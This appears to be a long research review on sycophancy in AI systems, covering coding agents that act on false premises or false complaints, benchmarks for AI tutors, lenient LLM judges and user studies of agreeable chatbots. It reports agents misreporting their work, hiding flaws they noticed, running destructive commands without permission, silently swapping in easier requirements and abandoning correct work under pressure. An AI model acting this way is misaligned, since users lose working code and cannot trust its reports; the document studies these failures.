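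Agents sometimes notice that a request rests on a mistake but don't say so. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated customer-service conversations where the customer suggested a step that wouldn't help. In their reasoning, three Gemini models nearly always identified the flaw, but in 23% to 34% of those conversations they never told the customer.

The false belief in these requests is the user's, but agents also make unfounded assumptions of their own. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that such assumptions triggered 30.7% of decisive errors by agents working at a command line. One agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which means a program is missing, and concluded that it lacked permission. To avoid this error, the agent only needed to check its own assumption.

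### Bugs that someone has already fixed

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on outdated bug reports. Its benchmark, FixedBench, uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The researchers applied the developers' fix before the agent started, so the right response was to leave the program unchanged, though agents could still add tests, comments or documentation.

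Five models, running in four agent programs including Claude Code and Codex, made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the project was ready to run and the latest entry in its change history was the fix. The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models.

| Instruction | Unwanted changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Unwanted changes, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
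| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

The obvious way to find out whether a bug still exists is to reproduce it, or make it happen again. With the bug report alone, Sonnet tried this before editing in 49% of the runs where it correctly left the code unchanged, compared with 30% of the others. But telling it to reproduce the bug didn't help by itself. Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone in about 80% of runs with either of the last two instructions, yet it made far fewer unwanted changes when the instruction also presented doing nothing as acceptable. More reasoning made little difference. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that agents learn to act because nearly all their training tasks require a change.

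It is less clear how much harm the unwanted changes did. The benchmark counts any change to the program as a failure, and in 87% of Sonnet's failed runs the agent fixed a problem similar to the reported one. Some of those fixes may have been improvements, though a developer would still have to review them.

Agents that investigate computer networks have a similar problem. In *FaulT-Bench* (2026), three agents received fault reports about healthy networks. They correctly ruled out the reported symptom, but in 11% to 24% of the runs that produced an answer, they kept searching and presented a harmless condition as the fault.

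Telling a model that it may leave code unchanged makes it more likely to do so even when a bug is only partly fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already tried and failed to fix the bug. Given only the bug report, Sonnet left the code unchanged in 71% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. With the instruction that had worked best on fixed bugs, the figures rose to 81% and 94%.

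A likely reason is that the agent tests only the example in the report. If the colleague had corrected the delivery charge on the shop's website but forgotten its phone app, an agent that tried the website would find free delivery and stop. *SWE-Residual* (2026) found that agents tend to rely on earlier work to decide what remains to be done. Some files had to change in a full solution, but an earlier attempt had missed them. Agents changed these files in 40% to 48% of runs when they started from scratch, but in only 7% to 15% when they continued the earlier attempt. They often opened the files without changing them.

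The longer instruction prevented few working repairs in FixedBench. Sonnet fixed 8.7% of the partly repaired bugs with the report alone and 6.0% with the instruction, a difference of about four tasks. These bugs were hard, and Sonnet fixed only 27% of them even when it started from the original code. So the instruction mostly stopped Sonnet from making attempts that would have failed. However, with the instruction, the agent may also tell the user that a bug is gone when it is still there.

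### Wrong diagnoses and false complaints

A user can report a real bug but explain it incorrectly. XYEval tested this by adding plausible but wrong suggestions to coding tasks, beginning with words such as "I think the issue is in". An AI model that knew the correct solution wrote the suggestions. The tasks were otherwise unchanged, so an agent could still succeed by ignoring the suggestion. The table shows the share of tasks solved in SWE-bench Verified and in Terminal-Bench, where an agent does jobs by typing commands.

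| Model | SWE-bench Verified, original | With wrong suggestion | Terminal-Bench, original | With wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 69% | 67% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 71% | 69% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80% | 71% | 67% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 76% | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 64% | 77% | 58% |

When agents followed the wrong suggestion, they usually accepted it as fact without evaluating it. A general warning that users may ask for the wrong thing eliminated the drop for Gemini 3.7 Flash on Terminal-Bench but barely reduced it on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the SWE-bench Verified drop remained even when the warning named the false suggestion, so part of it may have another cause.

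Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models 538 buggy Python programs with a correct diagnosis, a wrong one or none. For the three open-weight models, a wrong diagnosis was worse than none. Models usually labelled the wrong diagnoses as incorrect when asked to judge them separately, so the paper concludes that models know an instruction is wrong and follow it anyway. But that test contained only wrong diagnoses, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have scored perfectly.

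The false premise can also be in an outdated file. Many projects include a file for coding agents, AGENTS.md, that describes how the code is organised. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents with an AGENTS.md that no longer matched the code. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, but both agents usually followed the outdated file when writing new code. After the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, both agents followed the existing code in about nine out of ten choices and reported the conflicts they found in every run.

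Users may also blame working code for a fault that lies elsewhere. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which the agent received a false complaint about work that was already correct. The agent had evidence supporting the work but no way to settle the complaint, so it should have kept the work and asked for more information. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48% and MiniMax M2.7 in 60%. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a website's security certificate after noting that there was no replacement and that removing it would disable secure connections.

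GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 caused damage in 42% of runs, but in 13% under a rule that required new, checkable evidence before any reversal. Every complaint in the test was false, so the result doesn't show how often the rule would block a necessary repair.

In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) also tested valid complaints. Telling agents to be more stubborn protected correct work only by making them reject valid hints too. It worked better to have the agent record its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence before it read the user's reply. In one test of code changes, this lowered the rate at which Gemini 4.0 Argon abandoned correct work from 8.9% to zero. Writing the same record after reading the complaint helped very little, which suggests that a complaint affects how an agent weighs evidence it already has.

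### Requests to keep improving finished code

Refactoring means restructuring working code without changing what it does. It has no obvious stopping point, and a user may ask for it in the mistaken belief that clean code still needs work. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would stop. The test used 50 short reference solutions to standard programming problems and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated developer asked for refactoring ten times in a row and could not say what to change or why. Each of five models worked on all 60 codebases, for a total of 3,000 turns.

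The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 turns, about 15%. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped after about three turns on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after about five, while the three GPT models usually continued until the end or close to it. The researchers measured the volume of editing as follows:

Churn before stopping = lines added, deleted or edited before the first turn without a change ÷ lines in the original code

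On the short programs, average churn ranged from 8 for Sonnet to 31 for GPT-5.4. An agent with a churn of 31 would change 1,550 lines while working on a 50-line program. Churn is always divided by the original length, so it rises quickly when an agent rewrites code it added. On the much longer student projects, churn was between 0.5 and 0.9.

The first round of edits was often useful. Complexity and other signs of poor design fell sharply after it, then levelled off, while the programs' parts became more dependent on one another. An agent could reasonably have stopped after one pass. Opus stopped earliest on the short programs but resumed when the requests continued, and its later edits came to almost seven times the size of the original code.

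The paper also reports that agents said no change was needed but edited code in the same turn. For Opus on the student projects, the figure was 72% of the turns with such a statement. But the researchers found the statements by searching for keywords. An agent that writes "I simplified the loop, and no further changes are needed" would match the search without contradicting itself. Of the roughly 600 turns the search flagged, about 170 contained edits, and the researchers counted those turns as false alarms when they measured the search's accuracy.

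This user was deliberately demanding, and few real developers would ask ten times without giving a reason. But in a smaller test with a simulated expert who gave concrete directions, the agent changed even more code before it stopped.

### When the agent's own mistakes become the premise

An agent can also give the user a false belief. If it wrongly reports that a feature works, the user's next request may depend on that feature. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. In one session, an agent said its change ensured that the necessary database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command that would have created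 a table.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured what happens when later work builds on such mistakes. BOBA-Bench contains 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, using the code left by the previous one, and received no feedback. Hidden tests checked the work after every request. On average, ten models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 67% of the chains.

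The drop from 95% to 51% doesn't by itself show that mistakes spread. If each request succeeded independently 95% of the time, an agent would get through all 20 without a failure in only 36% of chains:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The agents did slightly better than that, completing 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking anything. Better evidence comes from giving agents the same request on two versions of a project. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when the code contained an undetected mistake than when they started from the developers' code. Agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests was almost as good a starting point as human-written code, so the extra failures came from the mistakes rather than from who wrote the code.

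BOBA-Bench shows how poorly agents check finished work, though the mistakes they missed were made by agents, and no user argued for them. When the ten models reviewed equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the chains, they were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted at least 77% of the incorrect solutions, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Current models did far better in Farrag's study, but the programs there were small. The incorrect solutions in BOBA-Bench belonged to whole projects, and an agent had already judged each one complete.

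When the agent was told after each failed request that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair its work, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 to 22 points, but the repairs broke working features slightly more often. For two models, naming the failing test once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that the work had failed.

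When the researchers wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions, the share of completed projects fell by at most 2 percentage points. Agents in the study by Mao and colleagues did much worse with false complaints, perhaps because they had no way to check them. A coding agent can usually check a complaint by running its program again.

### When an agent should object

An agent's job is arguably to do what the user asks, and developers have good reasons to want this. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and describes agents that ignored explicit instructions even after repeated complaints, and some that ran destructive commands without permission. Agents also replace requirements with easier ones. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026), an agent that was asked to list its departures from the task before coding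 admitted to choosing the "simplest implementation" and called this "a judgment call".

However, a user who reports a bug usually wants an edit only as a means to a working program. If the agent silently overrides the request or silently carries it out, the user remains unaware of a conflict that the agent could have reported. How strongly the agent should object depends on the kind of mistake.

A false belief about the code is the clearest case, because the agent can often test it. If a user asks the agent to make 50-euro orders ship free and they already do, the agent should say so, show the test result and leave the function alone. If it can't test the belief, it should ask for the missing evidence before changing working code. It also has to ask what the user wants when the false belief makes the request unclear. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) introduces a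 benchmark of programming problems with faulty premises of this kind, which prevent a model from writing the code the user intended.

An unwise design choice is different, since the user may have reasons that the agent doesn't know. Suppose the user wants the 50-euro limit copied into six files instead of stored in one place. This will make the limit harder to change later, but the user might be preparing a demonstration for the next morning. The agent should give a one-sentence warning and then do the work. If the step is hard to undo, such as deleting old orders, it should wait for an answer first. Refusal seems right only when the choice would seriously harm other people, for example by exposing customers' card numbers.

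If a request is a matter of taste, such as a preference for the name `is_delivery_free`, the agent should make the change without objecting. A tenth request to refactor might also be a matter of taste, but the agent can't tell what the user would like better. Asking the user for a specific goal is then more useful than rewriting the code again. Agents asked for one in 275 of the 454 turns in which they left the code unchanged.

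Bui proposes a similar rule for complaints about finished work. If the agent has good evidence that the work is correct, it should ask which case failed when the complaint is vague, and investigate when the complaint is specific. If its evidence is weak, it should still ask about a vague complaint but act on a specific one.

The questions also have to suit the user. *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build software for simulated users with different levels of expertise. The software passed more than 75% of the tests for requested features when the user was a software architect, but fewer than 25% when the user couldn't code. The simulated users also differed in how they described and checked the work, so the gap can't be attributed to mistaken requests alone. Someone who can't code probably won't know which comparison is wrong, but can say what the shop charged for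 a 50-euro order.

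## How tests of correction are built and scored

On some tests of correction, a tutor can get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

### Why a test needs right claims as well as wrong ones

The table shows how often each of two hypothetical tutors would respond correctly on a one-sided test, where every claim is wrong, and on a two-sided test, where half the claims are right. Neither tutor reads the student's work. One answers every claim with "That's not right," and the other with "Yes, that's right."

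| Tutor | 100 wrong claims | 50 wrong and 50 right claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always objects | 100% | 50% |
| Always agrees | 0% | 50% |

The first tutor knows no more than the second, but only the two-sided test reveals this. Three measures describe what such a test finds:

- Detection rate = P(tutor objects | the claim is wrong)
- False-alarm rate = P(tutor objects | the claim is right)
- Balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2

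The tutor that always objects has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and the one that always agrees has 0% for both. Both tutors have a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss. The over-validation rate in the logic study described earlier is 1 minus the detection rate. Balanced accuracy shouldn't replace the two rates, though. A tutor with 80% detection and 10% false alarms scores 85%, the same as one with 95% detection and 25% false alarms, even though the second would be much more irritating to use.

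Tests that contain only wrong answers have misled researchers about real models. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) asked five small open-weight models whether a student had made a mistake, showing them either the student's last message or the whole conversation. All five scored higher with the whole conversation on two collections that contained only wrong answers, but lower on a third, where three-quarters of the answers were right.

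On the third collection, models given only the last message flagged 56.5% of wrong answers and 55.6% of right ones. Given the whole conversation, they flagged 79.3% and 79.8%. The extra context made them object more often to both right and wrong answers, so their balanced accuracy stayed at about 50%.

A benchmark can include correct work and still leave false alarms out of a score. *EduFair-Bench* has raters mark mistake recognition as "not applicable" when the student has made no mistake, so a needless correction neither raises nor lowers the tutor's score on that measure.

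In *TrussTutor-Bench*, a test of flawed work alone would have hidden the largest difference between models. GLM-5.3-Flash found and located 93% of one kind of error, and Gemini 4 Argon at least 96%. When the student insisted that correct work was wrong, Gemini confirmed the work in 98.5% of cases and GLM in only 46.5%. The student applied pressure only when the work was correct and asked a neutral question when it was flawed, so GLM may have been deferring to the student, or it may often reject correct work even without pressure. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing both correct and flawed work, each with a neutral and a pressured request.

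Tests of coding agents also need both cases that require an edit and cases that don't. Without its partly fixed bugs, FixedBench would have given full marks to an agent that never edited anything.

### What the rates mean for a class

Suppose 25 students each hand in 40 answers, and 10% of the 1,000 answers are wrong. Their tutor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

- Wrong answers corrected: 100 × 80% = 80
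- Wrong answers missed: 100 × 20% = 20
- Right answers "corrected": 900 × 10% = 90

More than half of the tutor's 170 corrections would be mistaken. It would tell the average student that a right answer was wrong three or four times.

On a test where half of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same tutor would make 400 true corrections and 50 false ones, so 89% of its corrections would be right. A school that wants to know how far students can trust a correction therefore needs the two rates and an estimate of how often its own students are wrong.

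Ordinary accuracy, the share of all answers judged correctly, is even less useful here. The tutor judges 890 of the 1,000 answers correctly, while one that always agrees would judge 900 correctly. Likewise, a checker that approved every correct answer in Imran and Bulathwela's test set would judge about 97% of them correctly but miss every flawed explanation.

### Benchmarks that score tutors' replies

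A good correction requires more than objecting to a mistake. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduced MRBench, which scores eight qualities of a tutor's reply separately. It has 192 maths conversations that stop just after a student makes a mistake or shows confusion. Human raters labelled the next reply from seven models and from human tutors. The table gives the percentage of replies with the best label on five of the qualities.

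| Tutor | Identifies the mistake | Locates it | Withholds the answer | Gives useful guidance | Makes the next step clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 84 | 53 | 76 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94 | 84 | 81 | 77 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet | 85 | 70 | 95 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini | 63 | 40 | 68 | 38 | 43 |
| Expert human | 76 | 63 | 91 | 67 | 76 |

The models are long out of date, but the results show why the qualities need separate scores. GPT-4 and Llama found mistakes equally well, yet GPT-4 gave away the answer in almost half of its replies, leaving the student little to do. The benchmark is one-sided, so a tutor that always objected would score well in the first column but not the second.

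*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that tested automatic grading on the same kind of data. More than 50 teams built programs to label tutors' replies the way human raters had. The competition kept four of the qualities in the table but left out whether the tutor withheld the answer.

In the test set, 74% of the replies clearly identified the mistake, so a program that answered "yes" every time would have been 74% accurate. The organisers ranked the teams by macro F1 instead, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the labels "yes", "to some extent" and "no" equal weight. A program that always answered "yes" scored 0.28. The best program scored 0.72 for identifying the mistake and 0.71 for the clarity of the next step, but only 0.60 for locating the mistake and 0.58 for guidance.

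*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) scores each conversation against its own criteria. The benchmark has 1,490 conversations in six science and maths subjects, and 828 include images of student work, such as handwritten solutions. Subject experts wrote 15,220 pass-or-fail criteria. A reply earns five points for meeting an important criterion and one point for a minor one, and loses five for a serious fault, such as revealing the answer when the student needs a hint. Claude Sonnet 4 is used to check which criteria each reply meets.

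On average, models met 53% of the criteria about identifying a student's incorrect steps and 54% of those about identifying correct ones. A criterion may also require the tutor to calculate the size of the error, so these figures don't measure how often models detect mistakes. The researchers kept only conversations on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%, so models probably do better on typical mistakes.

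The benchmark makes detection too easy because, when a model has to assess a finished solution, the solution is always wrong and the instructions call it "incorrect". In one example, a student calculates how far an elk's weight is from a prediction but rounds too early and gets 10 kg instead of 8.13 kg. GPT-5, whose instructions said the solution was incorrect, identified the rounding error. ChatGPT's study mode, a version designed for learning, was asked to assess the solution without being told it was wrong, and called it "solid and accurate".

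Muse Spark leads the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *TutorBench* page with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader in the original paper, is still third with 55.7%, ahead of newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leaderboard doesn't include the models released in autumn 2026 and gives only overall scores, so Muse Spark's lead may come from better explanations or hints rather than from finding more mistakes.

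### What each design choice can hide

A test that scores a single reply puts tutors that correct gradually at a disadvantage. On Srinivasa and colleagues' benchmark, study mode scored 47% and GPT-5 scored 55%, partly because study mode often gave part of an answer and then asked the student a question. They left study mode out of their main ranking for this reason. A single reply also can't show whether a tutor sticks to its correction. In the long conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, nearly all the failures came after the first reply.

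To test tutors in longer conversations, researchers usually have another model play the student. This allows experiments that would be irresponsible with real students. Lee and colleagues, for example, gave tutors a deliberately wrong diagnosis of the simulated student's misconception. The student then solved a new problem in 80.8% of cases, compared with 76.6% after the right diagnosis and 78.5% after none. These differences could be due to chance. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated student may recover after almost any tutoring. Without a tutor, it kept its misconception and solved only 6.6% of the problems. A real student might recover less easily after hearing an explanation of a misconception they don't have.

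Using real students removes that doubt, but researchers can still measure the wrong thing. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms where human tutors checked 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM and found factual errors in only five. This is weak evidence about how often LearnLM missed students' mistakes, because a reply can ignore a mistake without saying anything false.

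The mistakes can be invented or documented. Invented ones are easy to produce in large numbers, and the right verdict is known in advance. However, *TrussTutor-Bench* inserts only two types of error, nearly always in the first or second step, so a model could partly guess where to look.

Documented misconceptions are closer to what students believe. Lee and colleagues started from 55 misconceptions that educators had validated, although a model wrote nearly half of the scenarios based on them. One drawback of published material is that a model may have seen it in training. When students disputed correct solutions to truss problems, GPT-5.6 Sol defended the solutions 19 percentage points more often for textbook problems than for new ones. Familiarity with the textbook problems is one possible explanation, but the researchers did not test it.

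A multiple-choice answer is easy to score, but it can't show whether a tutor would hedge, ask what the student meant or bury the correction in reassurance. The available options also affect the results. Imran and Bulathwela let models classify the explanation given with a correct answer as too brief to judge, and Gemma 4 26B put 12% of the flawed explanations in this category. A yes-or-no test would have forced it to decide whether each of those explanations showed a misconception. Small changes to the prompt's wording changed balanced accuracy by one point, but a redesign of the whole rubric lowered it by 27.

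Instructions can also raise scores. *TutorMoments Preview* uses 462 transcripts of real tutoring sessions. Models that were simply told to act as tutors gave too much help and missed chances to challenge the student. They did substantially better when the prompt reflected what the evaluation measured. Students who use an ordinary chatbot don't have that prompt.

Researchers can score either the tutor's message or the student's next attempt. The message shows whether the tutor pointed out the mistake, but the student may have ignored the message. A successful next attempt doesn't prove that the tutor corrected anything, because the student may have copied a method or worked out the problem alone.

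The student's next attempt is also hard to score. Lee and colleagues scored the same 2,250 conversations in several ways. The success rate was 42.1% when the student's final answer had to match the expected text exactly, and 81.3% when GPT-5-mini judged whether the student had understood. In about a quarter of the conversations that only the judge passed, the student had the right number in a different format. In the rest, the judge gave credit for a paraphrase or sound reasoning without the expected number. The best and worst of the five tutors were less than 7 percentage points apart under GPT-5-mini's scoring, so the scoring method affected the success rate far more than the choice of tutor did.

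### Why polite replies are hard to score

A polite correction can look much like agreement with the mistake. The hardest conversation for the competition's programs was about sharing 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies among seven people. The student worked out that each person would get 6, 9 and 3, but then objected that these amounts were not the same. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B both began their replies with "That's correct". GPT-4 then addressed the misunderstanding by explaining that the amounts didn't have to be the same, while Llama only agreed that they would be unequal.

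The human raters gave both replies the lowest label on all four qualities. Most of the programs' labels for this conversation disagreed with the human ones, but the human label for GPT-4 is debatable. A rater who judges its reply by the praise alone will conclude that it accepted the mistake, but the text after the praise could count as a correction.

An LLM judge can also miss the same mistakes as the tutor. If both miss a division by zero in a proof, the judge will approve the tutor's praise for the proof. A judge may be lenient even when it could find the mistake, as GPT-5.2 seems to have been when it flagged none of its own failures in EduFrameTrap.

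*Beyond Consensus* (2025) measured this leniency using feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. LLM judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Suppose that 70% of a tutor's feedback is valid and that the judge's rates are exactly 96% and 25%. The judge would then approve:

(70% × 96%) + (30% × 75%) = 89.7%

Going by the judges, the tutor would seem to give bad feedback about 10% of the time, when the real figure is 30%. Letting a minority of judges veto a piece of feedback worked better than a majority vote, but the judges missed so much invalid feedback that even the veto had limited value.

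Small models make especially poor judges. *CSTutorBench* (2026), a test of tutors for beginner programmers, found that small models were far too lenient when scoring, so the researchers switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and added human review. Maurya and colleagues tried two judges, one of them a small Llama model, and the judges' scores mostly correlated negatively with the human labels.

Detailed criteria seem to help AI judges agree with human raters. Srinivasa and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, when given the experts' criteria for each conversation, agreed with human raters 78% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 75% of the time. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests language teaching, the judge also sees an expert's reference answer. That judge matched the majority of human raters on 92% of 326 criteria. In the elk example, one criterion is that the tutor gives the correct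 residual of 8.13 kg. A judge can check that even if it couldn't find the student's rounding error on its own.

A judge also needs to see what came before a reply. *Good, now try the next one* is a fine response to a correct step but fails to correct a wrong one. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) therefore gives its judge the whole chat up to the message being scored. The researchers adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores on 100 chats matched their own, so its accuracy can only be measured on other chats.

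### What human checking adds and costs

Human labels can show how far a judge's score is off and in which direction. In the programming example, a team that knew the judge's two rates could work back from its approval rate to the share of valid feedback:

(89.7% − 75%) ÷ (96% − 75%) = 70%

The estimate is sensitive to small errors because a judge this lenient approves good and bad feedback at similar rates. An error of one percentage point in the judge's approval rate would shift the estimate by about five points. *Beyond Consensus* fits a more complex correction to a small set of human labels, and the largest error with that correction was 1.2%.

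Human checks can also support an automatic score. Lee and colleagues had three people rate 200 of their conversations. Among the 100 clearest, the majority of raters counted 88% as successes. Four LLM judges gave similar rates, from 85% to 89%, while exact matching gave only 52%. However, the individual raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.51), so one person's verdict would have been a much weaker standard than the majority's.

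People's time is the main resource these tests require. Maurya and colleagues needed more than 12,000 labels to rate 1,596 replies on eight qualities, and only 40 of the 192 conversations had a second rater. Srinivasa and colleagues collected 7,425 expert ratings, three for each of 2,475 criteria, to validate their judge on 250 conversations.

*TrussTutor-Bench* scores only the model's verdict and the number of the first wrong step. A computer can check both, so the benchmark needs neither a judge nor a human rater. Running thirteen models still cost about $2,000, which limited the researchers to one run per model. Because the benchmark does not score the explanation, a model can get full marks for naming the right step even if it tells the student the wrong reason.

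Most teams can check only a sample of a judge's verdicts. If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 100 will estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points, and a sample of about 400 will estimate it to within 3. Some of the sample should come from replies that every judge passed, because Kasneci and Kasneci found failures among such replies too.

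## What agreement does to users' beliefs and work

To learn whether an AI system's agreement leaves users worse off, researchers have to vary how readily it agrees and then measure what users believe and how well they do their work. Tests that score only the system's replies can't show this.

### Debugging with an agreeable chatbot

The most detailed experiment of this kind is in *Invisible Saboteurs*, the study mentioned earlier in which users repaired broken machine-learning code. The participants were 24 undergraduates at one university who knew the basics of machine learning. Each worked on two programs, one that predicted whether a person had a high income and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each.

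Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, listed the misconceptions in the student's message and passed the list to the chatbot. The agreeable chatbot had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs anyway. The corrective one had no such instructions and usually corrected the listed misconceptions. When a question contained no misconception, the two chatbots' answers were about equally accurate.

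The researchers scored each program with F1, a measure that is high only when a program finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the student had achieved:

Share of possible improvement = (student's score − original score) ÷ (score with every error fixed − original score)

Students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot. With the agreeable one they achieved 4.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement, and their results varied so widely (a standard deviation of 63 points) that some students must have made their programs worse.

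Before and after each session, the students also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers reversed the sign of the ratings for false statements, so a positive score always meant a correct belief. They compared the average score and the number of scores above zero. The average can rise without the number of correct beliefs changing. For example, a student who goes from −60 to −10 on a statement has become much less sure of a mistake, but the belief still counts as wrong.

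Adjusted for students' starting beliefs, the average score was about 22 points lower after using the agreeable chatbot than after using the corrective one. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly. The corrective chatbot reduced students' confidence in their initial wrong beliefs, while the agreeable one had no significant effect on it. Neither changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already correct. So the agreeable chatbot doesn't seem to have given students new misconceptions, but it left them more confident in their old ones than the corrective chatbot did.

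Even this effect may depend on how often someone uses chatbots. The paper's statistical model appears to put the gap at 22 points for less frequent users and about 4 points for frequent users. The 22-point figure may be based on very few people, since 15 of the 24 students used chatbots every day.

The students relied on both chatbots' advice about equally often, but they spent 47% of their time relying on bad advice with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. One student asked the agreeable chatbot about a mistaken idea, received irrelevant code for it, and spent several messages trying to make the code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. Part of the difference in time comes from how it was measured, because the researchers counted reliance as bad only when the chatbot had confirmed a mistaken idea, which the corrective chatbot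 seldom did. The students' program scores aren't affected by this definition.

Correction didn't always work. One student believed that the income program could not be overfitting because it used only six pieces of information about each person. Overfitting means fitting the training examples so closely that the program does badly on new ones. The corrective chatbot replied that the program was overfitting, which was one of the planted errors. The student dismissed the correction, left the error in place and later rated the chatbot's reliability low because of the disagreement.

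The experiment compared an affirming chatbot with a corrective one that had hints from the solutions. It did not include an ordinary chatbot or a group working alone, so the gap of about 45 points combines the harm done by affirmation with the help given by the corrective chatbot. An ordinary chatbot would probably have helped less than the corrective one because it would have had to find the errors itself.

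The researchers also encouraged students to begin with their own hypotheses. In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved similarly when users asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", which give a chatbot less to agree with.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

A chatbot can also reinforce a mistake without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this by asking 557 people to work out the rule behind the number sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the sequence suggests narrower rules, such as even numbers that go up by two.

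Participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
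| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Batista and Griffiths explain the rise in confidence with Bayes' rule. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that the numbers must go up by two and a 20% chance that they only have to be even. Suppose also that one in ten random even sequences happens to go up by two. If the chatbot shows 8-10-12 because it fits the user's guess, and the user treats it as an independent example, the narrow rule's probability becomes:

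(80% × 1) ÷ (80% × 1 + 20% × 0.1) ≈ 98%

The user is now almost certain of a false rule, even though the chatbot would have shown an example that fit the rule whether or not it was true. A random even sequence would have disproved the rule nine times out of ten.

The paper also proves that such examples bring a group of users no closer to the truth on average. Imagine 100 users with these beliefs, of whom 80 guess the narrow rule and 20 guess the true one. The 80 see a fitting example and become 98% sure of the narrow rule. The other 20 see random even numbers, since those fit their guess. Eighteen of them can then rule out the narrow rule, but two happen to see numbers that go up by two and also become 98% sure of it. The average probability of the narrow rule is:

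(82 × 97.6% + 18 × 0%) ÷ 100 ≈ 80%

This is where it started. Most of the users have become more confident, but the group has learned nothing about which rule is true.

The experiment supports the prediction about confidence better than the one about discovery. Confidence rose when examples fitted the user's guess and fell when they contradicted it, a difference far too large to be chance. The discovery rate was 8.4% in the first group and 14.1% in the second, a difference that could be chance. People clearly did much worse at discovery with ordinary GPT-5.1 than with random numbers. But the random numbers were given without regard to the user's guess, so that comparison doesn't test whether arguing against the guess helps.

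A fifth version of the chatbot praised users enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show. Of its users, 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone probably didn't cause the low rate with ordinary GPT-5.1. The choice of examples is a more likely cause. GPT-5.1 may have chosen examples that fit the user's guess because it interpreted the guess as a request for illustrations, not because it was trying to please the user.

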